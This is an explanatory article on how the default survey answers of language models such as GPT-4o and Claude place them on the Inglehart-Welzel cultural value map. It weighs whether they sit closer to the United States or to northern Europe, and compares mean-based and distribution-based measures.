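# Where language models fall among Western countries on cultural value maps

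## What do cultural value maps measure, and how far is the United States from the rest of the West?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that are trained on a very large body of writing and generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have asked these models questions from international values surveys and compared their answers with those of real populations. A model's default answers are the ones it gives when the prompt names no country or culture for it to represent. In most of these comparisons, the default answers look Western.

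Swedes and Americans are both Western but differ a good deal over religion and national pride, so a model whose answers are close to those of Swedes is clearly Western without much resembling the average American. Calling a model "Western" therefore leaves open whether its default answers are closer to those of the United States or to those of northern Europe and the other English-speaking countries.

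Much of the evidence comes from the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places each country by its average answers to ten survey items. The horizontal self-expression axis runs from survival values on the left (economic and physical security before all else) to self-expression values on the right (tolerance, trust, participation). The vertical secular axis runs from traditional values at the bottom (religion, national pride, deference to authority) to secular-rational values at the top. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on this map and found them closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The United States is an English-speaking country, but whether the result means the models are closest to the United States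 depends on how the map works and where the United States sits on it.

### The surveys behind the map

The World Values Survey (WVS) has sampled national populations in waves since 1981. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005), the standard account of the map, draws on four waves in eighty-one societies with a combined 85 percent of the world's population. The survey has since covered more than 100 countries, and its seventh wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study, a related programme, uses the same value questions in Europe. The current map is based on the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which combine the two datasets.

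Tao and colleagues used the three most recent waves, from 2005 to 2022. The WVS covered 95 countries and the European study 47, with 30 in both, for a total of 112 countries and 393,536 respondents. They excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten items had no valid answers in each of those countries, which left 107 points on the map.

In the 2017-2022 wave, most national teams interviewed people face to face, but according to World Values Survey documentation, the American team used web and telephone, and the Australian team used web and post. Three of the ten items concern God, abortion and homosexuality, and people may well answer such questions differently on a screen than in front of an interviewer. Some of the gap between the United States and a country with face-to-face interviews could therefore come from the survey method. This difference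 in method is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the American peculiarity described below already appeared in surveys from around 2000, but it is a reason not to read much into small distances.

### Ten items and two axes

Each of the ten items mainly measures one axis. The table gives the loadings that Inglehart and Welzel report. A loading, here between 0 and 1, measures how closely an item moves with its axis. Loadings are higher for country averages than for individuals because averaging cancels much of the random error in single answers. The answer scales come from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), except those for national pride and respect for authority, which come from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Johnson's doctoral thesis on evaluating AI systems.

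| Item | Main axis | Answer scale | Loading, country averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God in one's life | Secular | 1 to 10 | .91 | .70 |
| Autonomy (what children should learn) | Secular | −2 to 2 | .88 | .61 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | Secular | 1 to 10 | .82 | .61 |
| National pride | Secular | four options | .81 | .60 |
| More respect for authority | Secular | good, don't mind, bad | .73 | .51 |
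| Post-materialism | Self-expression | 1 to 3 | .87 | .59 |
| Happiness | Self-expression | 1 to 4 | .81 | .59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Self-expression | 1 to 10 | .77 | .58 |
| Signing a petition | Self-expression | 1 to 3 | .74 | .54 |
| Trust in other people | Self-expression | 1 to 2 | .46 | .44 |

Two of these are indices that combine several choices. For autonomy, respondents pick the qualities that children should learn at home. Choosing independence and determination moves the score in the opposite direction from choosing obedience and religious faith. For post-materialism, respondents choose the two most important goals for their country from a list of four. Goals such as keeping order and fighting inflation count as materialist, while those such as freedom and self-expression count as post-materialist.

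The questions on abortion and homosexuality use the same ten-point scale, from "never" to "always" justifiable, but belong to different axes. Across countries, opinion on abortion correlates with religion and deference, while Inglehart and Welzel treat acceptance of homosexuality as a sensitive measure of tolerance towards outsiders in general. A population can therefore be fairly relaxed about one and strict about the other. The questions on happiness and petition signing record how a person's life is going and what the person has done, which are not values in the everyday sense. Johnson makes a similar complaint about the WVS questionnaire as a whole, in which some items capture experience more than values.

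Inglehart's earlier version of the map used twenty-two variables, but a country missing any one of them drops out of the analysis, so the two authors cut the list to ten items asked in the same format in all four waves. They concede that these are not necessarily the most sensitive indicators, but little seems to be lost. The five-item secular axis correlates at .95 with the older eleven-variable version, and the five-item self-expression axis at .96.

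The axes also correlate with many attitudes that the ten items don't cover. Belief in heaven correlates at .88 with the traditional end of the secular axis, and the opinion that men make better political leaders than women correlates at .86 with the survival end of the other axis. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) adds that independent studies have found similar structures. These findings come from human populations, in which piety, national pride and strict views on abortion tend to occur together. A language model's answers may not follow the same pattern, so researchers need to check whether they do.

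The map's two dimensions account for 71 percent of the variation between countries in the ten items, with 46 percent on the secular axis and 25 percent on the self-expression axis. The map therefore leaves out nearly a third of the differences between countries on its own ten questions, and two countries can sit side by side on it yet answer several questions differently. Between individuals, the two dimensions account for only 39 percent of the variation.

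### From answers to a point

Inglehart and Welzel got their main result by calculating each country's mean on each item and running a factor analysis on those means. Tao and colleagues followed a procedure from the World Values Survey Association that starts with individual respondents and takes averages at the end.

1. Standardise each item. From every respondent's answer one subtracts the mean of all respondents and divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread). If the mean on a ten-point item were 6 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 9 would become +1. After this step a two-point scale and a ten-point scale count alike.
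2. Run a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the resulting axes until each item loads heavily on one of them and lightly on the other. Weights correct for the groups that each national sample over- or under-represents.
3. Each respondent now has two scores, PC1 for self-expression and PC2 for secular values. Rescale them to map units: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
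4. Average x and y over all respondents in a country's survey for a given year, then average over that country's survey years.

Tao and colleagues placed each model on the chart by standardising its ten answers with the human means and standard deviations, applying the weights from the human data and rescaling in the same way. A model's nearest country is the one at the smallest straight-line distance.

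That distance is ordinary school geometry. For two countries A and B,

d = √[(x_A − x_B)² + (y_A − y_B)²]

and with the rescaling written out,

d = √[(1.81 × difference in PC1)² + (1.61 × difference in PC2)²].

The constants 0.38 and −0.01 shift every country equally, so they don't affect the distances between countries. The multipliers make a gap in self-expression count about 12 percent more than an equal gap in secular values, because 1.81 is larger than 1.61. If two countries differ by 0.3 on PC1 and 0.4 on PC2, their gaps on the map are 0.54 and 0.64, and the distance between them is 0.84.

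Because the fourth step averages across survey waves, a country that took part in three waves gets a point somewhere in the middle of its positions between 2005 and 2022. If its values moved a lot in those years, the point may not match the population in any of the surveys, and a model that matched the country as it is now would appear some distance from the country's point.

Distances also can't be compared between studies unless both constructed their maps the same way. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses the same ten indicators, split into thirteen component variables, but takes the plain average of the standardised components on each axis. In its units, the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. On the map of Tao and colleagues, the distance from GPT-4o to Jordan is 4.10. A gap of 0.4 therefore represents a much larger difference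 on the first map than on the second.

### The borders are drawn by hand

Published versions of the map group countries into coloured shapes with names such as "Protestant Europe", "English-speaking" and "Catholic Europe". The World Values Survey's *Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* puts Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland in Protestant Europe. Studies of language models usually report their results by these groups, so it matters how the groups were drawn.

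Inglehart and Welzel call the location of each country on the map objective and the boundaries around groups of countries subjective. They did not derive the boundaries from the distances between countries, but used as a guide the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, which rests heavily on religion. They report that clustering algorithms give roughly similar groups, but they preferred to start from a theory and then test it.

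Britain's position shows how much freedom there is in drawing the borders. It lies where the English-speaking group and Protestant Europe meet, close to members of both, and the two authors say that a slight change to the border would have put it in Protestant Europe. They would also accept a single historically Protestant zone that merges Protestant Europe with every English-speaking country except Ireland. On that map, language models would fall in the Protestant zone, and the label wouldn't show whether they were closer to the United States or to northern Europe.

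Group borders have also moved between editions. Big Think reports that the 2020 map dropped the separate Baltic group, assigned Lithuania to Catholic Europe and made Estonia a Protestant island. Countries in different groups can still be close together on the map. Stefan Huyghe, in *Inglehart Welzel are Belgium and the United States truly cultural neighbors*, was surprised to find the two countries he knew best among the closest pairs, although Belgium belongs to Catholic Europe and the United States to the English-speaking group. His surprise is reasonable, since the map leaves out 29 percent of the variation. Because the two countries are so close on the map, a table could list a model that lands beside the United States as "near Catholic Europe".

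The groups still have an empirical basis. Inglehart and Welzel tested nine zones on data from 1995-1997, and eight had a statistically significant relationship with at least one axis. Membership of Protestant Europe correlates at .46 with secular values and at .41 with self-expression. English-speaking countries tend to score high on self-expression, but this tendency disappears after controlling for their wealth and the share of their workers in services. Rich service economies tend to score high on that axis whatever their language. After those controls, the English-speaking group remains distinctive on the secular axis, which is also where the United States, its largest member, stands apart.

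### Where the United States sits

On the map for about 2000, the United States had a more traditional value system than any other post-industrial society except Ireland. Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Germany were therefore all more secular. Inglehart and Welzel call the United States "a deviant case", with levels of religiosity and national pride comparable to those of some developing countries. It ranked among the most advanced societies on self-expression, but behind Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia. Inglehart and Welzel use these results to argue against the old idea that modernisation means becoming like America.

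Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, compared 65 societies over three survey waves and found that economic development is associated with a shift towards more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But a society's broad heritage, whether Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist, has a lasting effect on its values despite this shift. Members of different religions within one country differ much less than countries do, so this heritage belongs to the nation as a whole, and schools and mass media pass it on to people of every denomination. On this view, the United States is traditional despite its wealth partly because of its national heritage, and not just because of how many Americans belong to strict churches.

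The later book adds a mechanism based on the kind of work people do. The share of workers in industry correlates at .61 with secular values and −.21 with self-expression, while the share in services correlates at .19 with secular values and .73 with self-expression. As workers move from factories into offices, hospitals and shops, a country tends to move right on the map, towards self-expression, but hardly at all upwards, towards secular values. A rich service economy can therefore be strong on self-expression and still religious.

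It does not explain why the United States falls there and Britain or the Netherlands does not. Heritage, the obvious candidate, is a weak explanation in this case. The statistical tests treat it as a yes-or-no variable for belonging to a zone, and the United States belongs to the same zone as Britain, Australia and New Zealand, so the variable cannot account for differences among them. Inglehart and Welzel refer to the literature on American exceptionalism, the long-standing argument that the United States differs in kind from other rich democracies, but they leave most of the explaining to others.

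The evidence suggests that the United States has stayed in roughly the same place on the secular axis since 2000, relative to other countries. Big Think's commentary on the 2020 edition describes it as "an atypical member of the English-speaking group". Johnson, whose thesis reproduces the 2023 edition, still finds it more traditional on religion and authority than the western European countries near it on the map. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which announced that edition, reports that countries' positions relative to one another have been astoundingly stable since the early 1980s.

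Descriptions of the United States' position on self-expression have become less favourable. Johnson places the country nearer the survival side than Australia and the Nordic countries, and tentatively suggests that the state of American healthcare and democracy may be part of the reason. The United States may have moved toward survival values since 2000, but it is equally possible that the newer descriptions put the same gap in harsher terms, since Sweden and Australia already scored higher on self-expression then.

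The association describes a general drift over the decades towards the upper right of the map, as populations grow richer, better educated and longer-lived. If Americans drifted at the same pace as everyone else, they would become more secular but stay just as far behind. But Daryani and colleagues review evidence that societies change at very different speeds, that some reverse, and that in several advanced democracies rising self-expression values provoked a traditionalist reaction. Comparisons that reach back to the first wave are also weaker because the 1981 American survey left out the post-materialism questions. Inglehart and Welzel used results from the 1980 National Election Survey instead, which is sensible but affects the item with the highest loading on the self-expression axis.

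The formula above gives the distance between any two countries from their scores, which the association publishes (the World Values Survey offers those for the 2022 edition as a spreadsheet). The distances that Tao and colleagues report for their models also set a lower limit on the distance between the United States and Sweden. The countries nearest to GPT-3.5-turbo on their map are Sweden at 0.24, Norway at 0.58 and Denmark at 0.74. The United States is not among these three, so it must lie at least 0.74 from the model. That distance can't exceed the distance from the United States to Sweden plus the 0.24 from Sweden to the model, so the United States must lie at least 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50 from Sweden.

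This is a minimum, and the true distance may be much larger. The same calculation puts Sweden and Denmark between 0.50 and 0.98 apart, so Protestant Europe is not tightly clustered either, and the minimum alone does not prove that Americans are further from Swedes than Danes are. The method sets no limits on the distance between the United States and Canada, because neither country is among the three nearest to any of the models for which Tao and colleagues list neighbours. Canada ranks above the United States on the secular axis, but the ranking does not show how far apart they are.

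The English-speaking countries vary widely in how traditional or secular their values are. Around 2000, Ireland and the United States were the two most traditional of the rich countries, while Britain resembled the countries of Protestant Europe. The United States, the group's largest member, was near its traditional end rather than in the middle. A model that lands beside New Zealand or Britain is near the English-speaking countries but may still be closer to the Netherlands than to the United States.

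## Which countries do models land next to on the Inglehart-Welzel map?

On Tao and colleagues' map, the countries closest to four OpenAI models are Finland, the Netherlands, Australia and Sweden. The United States is not among the three closest countries for any of the models. OpenAI has since released newer models, but researchers still compare later placements with these.

### How the models answered the ten questions

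The study tested five versions of GPT that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. The researchers put one of the ten map questions in each prompt, in English, and told the model to answer without giving reasons. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. At that setting, a model gives almost the same answer every time.

Each survey question followed a sentence that gave the model an identity. The basic version was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Nine other versions replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen". A model's point on the map is the mean of its positions under the ten versions. GPT-3's point comes from the basic version alone, because OpenAI withdrew the model before the other nine were tested.

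None of these sentences names a country, so the replies count as default answers, but the sentences do give the model a role. The map's scaling puts the average respondent close to the centre. A model that followed "average human being" literally, and accurately reproduced how people around the world answer, would therefore land near the centre too. All five models instead leaned towards self-expression. Either they ignored the word "average" or their representation of the average person was skewed, and the test can't show which.

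Several of the questions also assume a respondent with a life and a country. The model has to report how proud it is "to be your nationality" though it has none, choose aims for "this country" when it is unclear which country is meant, and rate the importance of God in its life. A model might give lukewarm answers about God and national pride because neither question applies to it. The map counts such answers as secular, and northern Europe is more secular than the United States. Some of the models' apparent closeness to northern Europe could therefore come from having no nation and no religion. Tao and colleagues warn that people and models may arrive at survey answers in very different ways.

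### The nearest countries in the original study

The table lists the three countries nearest to each model, with their distances. The United States is never among them, so the last column gives the third country's distance as the minimum distance to the United States.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | United States, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Andorra, 0.21 | Netherlands, 0.45 | 0.45 |
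| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Switzerland, 0.28 | Iceland, 0.31 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Iceland, 0.97 | New Zealand, 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Norway, 0.58 | Denmark, 0.74 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries is 2.42, and its distance from Uruguay is about 1.57, so a distance of 0.20 is a close match. The difference between Finland at 0.20 and Andorra at 0.21 isn't meaningful, because a model's position shifts so much with the wording of the prompt.

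Of the twelve places in the table, nine go to countries in Protestant Europe, two to English-speaking countries and one to Andorra, a small, mainly Catholic state between France and Spain. Tao and colleagues give the first two groups equal weight in their summary, but the models are closer to Protestant Europe overall. English-speaking countries appear only in the list for GPT-4, which has the loosest fit. Its nearest country is more than four times as far from it as Finland is from GPT-4o.

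Some minimums in the last column are more informative than others. Based on the list alone, the United States could be the fourth-nearest country to GPT-4-turbo, at a distance of 0.32, though that would be surprising given how much more traditional Americans are than the Dutch. For GPT-4, the United States must be nearly a full unit away, but Australia and New Zealand are hardly any closer.

The distances for GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo also fit poorly with the article's description of their positions on the secular axis, which puts GPT-4-turbo on the more traditional side and GPT-4 close to the global average. GPT-4-turbo is 0.21 from the Netherlands, one of the more secular countries on the map, while two of the three countries nearest to GPT-4 are English-speaking. The description would fit better if the two models were swapped, so one passage may have the labels reversed. The conclusion about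 the United States holds either way, because it is not on either model's list of nearest countries.

An earlier version of the study, *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), used only the basic wording and found GPT-4 closest to Andorra and Finland (both at a distance of 0.36), followed by Germany (0.50), the Netherlands (0.54) and Switzerland (0.57). All five are in continental Europe. The United States therefore ranked sixth or lower, at a distance of at least 0.57.

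The countries' positions did not change between the two versions. GPT-3, which answered a single wording in both, has the same average distance to all countries, 2.39, in each. GPT-4's position did change. Finland was 0.36 away from it in the earlier version but is outside the top three in the later list, and so at least 0.98 away. GPT-4 therefore moved by at least 0.62. The nine extra wordings could have caused this, as could a change in the model that OpenAI was serving. If the later article did swap the labels, the real movement may have been much smaller, because its list for GPT-4-turbo, headed by the Netherlands and Switzerland, looks more like the old list for GPT-4.

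### What happened when GPT-4o answered as a Finn

Tao and colleagues then added a country to the instruction, for example "You are an average human being born in Finland and living in Finland", and repeated this for each of the 107 countries. They wanted to know whether this technique, which they call cultural prompting, brought a model's answers closer to those of the named country.

For GPT-4o it did so in 71 percent of countries. The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. But among the countries that GPT-4o already resembled, several lost their match. The five largest increases were these:

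| Country named in the prompt | Distance without the instruction | Distance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | 2.23 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | 2.13 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | 2.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | 1.54 |

GPT-4o was closer to Finland by default than when it was instructed to answer as a Finn. Its default answers were 0.20 from Finland and its Finnish answers were 2.43 away, so the two sets of answers must be at least 2.23 apart. That is farther than the default answers were from Uruguay. These distances don't show the direction of the shift. GPT-4o may have caricatured Finns as more secular and more liberal than they are, or it may have erred the other way.

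In either case, GPT-4o's default answers fall close to Finland on the map for some reason other than the model's idea of how a Finn would answer.

The same experiment offers a good test of whether GPT-4o's default is American. If the model already answered as an average American, telling it that it was born and lives in the United States should hardly change its answers. The United States is not among the five countries with the largest increases in distance, the smallest of which is Taiwan's 1.54. The American instruction therefore worsened the match by at most 1.54, and it may well have improved it, as the equivalent instructions did for most countries. An improvement would count against an American default, because it would show that the model's answers had to change to resemble those of Americans. An unchanged distance would settle little, because the answers can move on the map while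 staying equally far from the United States. The useful measurement is the distance between the model's default answers and its answers under the American instruction.

### Placements from 2026

Later placements are more scattered. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They queried the commercial models in May 2026 and the freely downloadable ones in July. The coordinates below are their averages across the ten introductory sentences from the earlier study.

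Two of the twelve models have no position on the map because placing a model requires answers to all ten questions. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride.

The table lists the other ten, where x is the self-expression score and y is the secular score. The last column shows the distance from GPT-4o, calculated by applying the distance formula to the published coordinates. GPT-4o is the starting point because it appears in both studies.

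| Model | Developer's base | x | y | Distance from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.38 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
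| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.83 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

All ten models have a positive x, which puts them in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as confirmation that models lean towards Western positions, but a model could land in that half without being near either Sweden or the United States. On the earlier map, Uruguay was only about 1.57 from GPT-4o.

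They also point out that the mean of the ten models, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 from a GPT reference point of (3.35, 0.50) taken from Tao and colleagues. But the models range from −1.72 to 3.96 on the secular axis, and their mean is near the reference point largely because very secular and fairly traditional models offset each other. Only Yi-6B and GPT-4o are within half a unit of it. GPT-4o's own position, 0.45 from the reference point, is the better check.

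OpenAI's two models are 3.05 units apart, while GPT-4o's nearest neighbour in the table is Yi-6B, a small Chinese model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 2.39 units from GPT-4o, and almost all of that distance is on the self-expression axis. If these positions are right, no single country is nearest to all language models, and a result for one OpenAI model can't be assumed to hold for the rest. But the positions are uncertain, since a friendlier or blunter prompt moved one model by 2.41 units.

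### Why Claude's coordinates do not yet name a country

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.28 on self-expression values, far below GPT-4o's 3.66. The United States also scores lower on that axis than Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, so Claude may be closer to Americans than GPT-4o is. Checking this requires coordinates for the United States and the other countries on the same scale, but Nguyen and Ahmad print coordinates only for the models.

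Taking the countries from another version of the map would probably give the wrong ones, because the versions standardise answers differently. Tao and colleagues standardised each answer by the spread between individual people. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged the answers within each country, then standardised by the spread between countries, which is smaller because averaging removes the differences among people in the same country.

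Suppose the answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 3 between individuals and 1.5 between country averages. A country whose average is 1.5 points above the mean scores 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 by the first method and 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 by the second, so the same answers put it twice as far from the middle on that item.

Both studies then rescale to map units with the same constants, which makes the maps look alike but can't correct differences that arose earlier. Nguyen and Ahmad also don't mention rotating the axes, which Tao and colleagues did to separate self-expression from secular values. If they skipped this step, "right" and "up" may not mean quite the same thing on the two maps. GPT-4o's similar coordinates on both maps don't establish a common scale, because different scales could agree at one point.

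Nguyen and Ahmad also used fewer countries than the earlier study. They kept only the 88 with complete data on all ten questions, compared with 107 before, and they attribute most of the difference to missing answers in several European countries. Some of the countries nearest to the models on the earlier map may therefore be absent from theirs. To find Claude's nearest country, someone would have to run the 88 countries through the same calculation and measure the distances. Until those figures are published, the coordinates show only that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is on the self-expression side, slightly above the middle of the secular axis, and closer to the centre than GPT-4o.

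### The Economist's test of 25 models

In July 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 models, including some much newer than GPT-4o. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an Italian account of the test, all except Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931, landed in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash landed beyond Sweden, the country with the strongest self-expression values.

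Some models were also more secular than every country on the map. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech account, reports that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. It also places several models beyond Sweden, while Il Post names two.

Newstream's claim about GPT doesn't fit well with Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates, which put GPT-4o at 0.18 on the secular axis, barely above the middle. Newstream doesn't specify which GPT models it means, and newer ones may differ from GPT-4o. The two tests may also have used different prompts and constructed the axes differently. Still, the two results give quite different positions for OpenAI's models on the axis that most clearly separates the United States from northern Europe.

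Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at the other end. Il Post calls Grok 4.2 the most conservative model in the test, and Tunguz, an investor who commented on the published chart, describes Grok as standing alone on the traditional side. Its nearest country could therefore plausibly be the United States. But Grok may be more traditional than other chatbots without being as traditional as Americans, and neither account gives its distance from any country.

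Tunguz also notes that two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the range on the secular axis. Newstream's statement that DeepSeek is the most secular can therefore be true of only some of the company's models.

The Condensed concepts blog post *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* observes that the models on the chart are far from almost everyone and that just a few are close to the English-speaking countries. This gives some support for placing models near the English-speaking cluster, but it is one reader's impression of a printed figure, so it can't outweigh the distances measured in the earlier study. It also doesn't show which English-speaking countries those few models are close to.

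More importantly, most of the models are far from any country. Il Post reports that their answers were often more secular, and more favourable to environmental causes and civil rights, than the average respondent's in any country surveyed. A model that gives enough of these out-of-range answers ends up outside the area of the map that the countries occupy.

### What "nearest" means outside the cloud of countries

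The calculation finds the country with the smallest distance to the model, so it always returns one, whether that distance is 0.2 or 20. When a model sits among the countries on the map, the result usually means that a real population gives similar answers, at least as far as the two axes capture them. A model far outside the group is matched to whichever country is at the edge on that side.

If country A is at (2, 1) and country B is at (1.2, −0.2), a model at (2.2, 1) is 0.20 from A and 1.56 from B, nearly eight times as far. A model at (5, 1) is 3.00 from A and 3.98 from B. A is still the nearest country, but B is only a third farther away, and the model resembles neither. A table that listed only the nearest country would show "A" in both cases.

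GPT-4 in the original study is closest to Australia, but no country on the map is a good match for it. Its three nearest countries are all between 0.86 and 0.98 away, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each have a country within about 0.2. The two small Qwen models are a clearer case of a poor match. Their secular scores of 3.77 and 3.96 are so high that the models fall outside the frame of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart, which marks them at the top edge.

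Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash are the two models that fall beyond the Swedish average, and their nearest country could easily still be Sweden. That would show the direction in which they overshoot, but it wouldn't mean that they hold Swedish values.

The way models answer makes them likely to overshoot. A country's score is an average over thousands of people who disagree, while a model that always gives the same reply is scored like a country in which everyone agrees. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they gave a valid answer, an average a country could reach only if every respondent chose 10.

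On the trust question, a model can give the same answer as most people in a country and still score almost twice as high as that country. Suppose 30 percent of respondents worldwide say that most people can be trusted. If we score trust as 1 and distrust as 0, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46. A country in which 70 percent say yes gets a standardised score of (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.46 = 0.87, while a model that says yes gets (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.46 = 1.52.

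A model that answered all ten questions exactly as the typical Swede does could therefore land beyond Sweden. A model that gave the most common American answer to every question would likewise miss the United States, and might well land nearest another country. Averaging over ten wordings helps only if the model's answers vary between them. Studies that compare whole distributions of answers avoid part of this problem, because their comparisons include how respondents divide as well as the average.

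The direction in which a model leaves the cloud therefore affects which country wins, and it can work for or against the United States. Compare the United States with Sweden alone. If we join the two points with a straight line and draw a second line at right angles through the midpoint, every model on one side of the second line is closer to the United States and every model on the other side is closer to Sweden. The United States is to the left of Sweden on the map and below it. Let p be the gap between them on the self-expression axis and q the gap on the secular axis. A model that is r units to the right of the midpoint and h units below it is closer to the United States when

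h × q > r × p.

With made-up gaps of p = 1 and q = 1.5, a model 3 units to the right of the midpoint is closer to the United States only if it is also more than 2 units below the midpoint. A model with strong self-expression values can therefore be closer to Americans than to Swedes only if it is also markedly traditional. Models that are both secular and extreme on self-expression, as several in The Economist's test seem to be, are closer to Sweden, no matter how extreme they are.

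On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Phi3-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B are all below and to the right of the middle. These four are the models most likely to have the United States as their nearest country, if any do. But Australia, New Zealand and Ireland are on the same side of the map and could be nearer. GPT-4o-mini is so far to the right, at 6.05, that even its nearest country might not resemble it at all.

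## Do comparisons of whole answer distributions put the United States first?

The Inglehart-Welzel map averages each country's answers into a single point, which hides disagreement within the country. Other studies compare the full distribution of answers to each survey question, matching the share of a population that chose each option against the share that a model gives it. The United States comes first or second in the published rankings that use this method, although it was never among the three nearest countries in Tao and colleagues' lists. But the distribution-based rankings include no Nordic country, so they can't show whether the models are closer to Americans or to Swedes.

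### How GlobalOpinionQA compares a model with a country

The best-known dataset for such comparisons is GlobalOpinionQA, from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, it lists the share of respondents in each country who chose each option.

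The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and the beginning of a reply that stops just before the chosen letter. They then record the probability the model assigns to each letter. If the model gives 70 percent to A and 30 percent to B, they treat it like a country where 70 percent of people chose A.

They then compare the two distributions. Let P be the model's distribution, Q the country's, and M the average of the two, option by option. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

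JSD = ½ Σ P × log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the options. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this number, and the similarity is 1 minus the distance. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions that its people answered.

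One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. If all the remaining answers were for democracy, the formula gives similarities of 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. The United States comes first of the three, but the match is poor because the model put almost all its weight on one answer, while Americans were split.

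### When means and distributions disagree

The map compares average answers, and the country closest to a model by average can be the farthest from it by distribution. Suppose a model always answers 2 on a three-point question. In country A, half the people answer 1 and half answer 3. In country B, 70 percent answer 2 and 30 percent answer 3. Country A is closer by average, since its average is also 2, but country B is closer by distribution, since most people there give the same answer as the model.

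| | Answers 1 | Answers 2 | Answers 3 | Mean | Jensen-Shannon similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Country A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Country B | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.59 |

The model matches country A perfectly when we compare means, even though nobody there gives the model's answer. Comparing whole distributions puts the model much closer to country B, where most people give that answer. Neither method is wrong, because the mean shows the centre of a population's answers and the distribution shows how many people would give the model's answer.

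Jensen-Shannon similarity ignores the order of the answer options. If a model always answers 1 on a ten-point scale, its similarity is 0 both to a country where everyone answers 2 and to one where everyone answers 10.

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option also scores higher with countries whose people largely agree with one another. If the model always answers yes to a two-option question, its similarity is 0.44 with a country where half the people say yes, 0.59 where 70 percent do and 0.77 where 90 percent do. The model gives the majority answer in both of the last two countries, but its score is much higher with the more united one. On questions about tolerance, this would raise the score of a country with a large liberal majority and lower the score of one that is closely divided.

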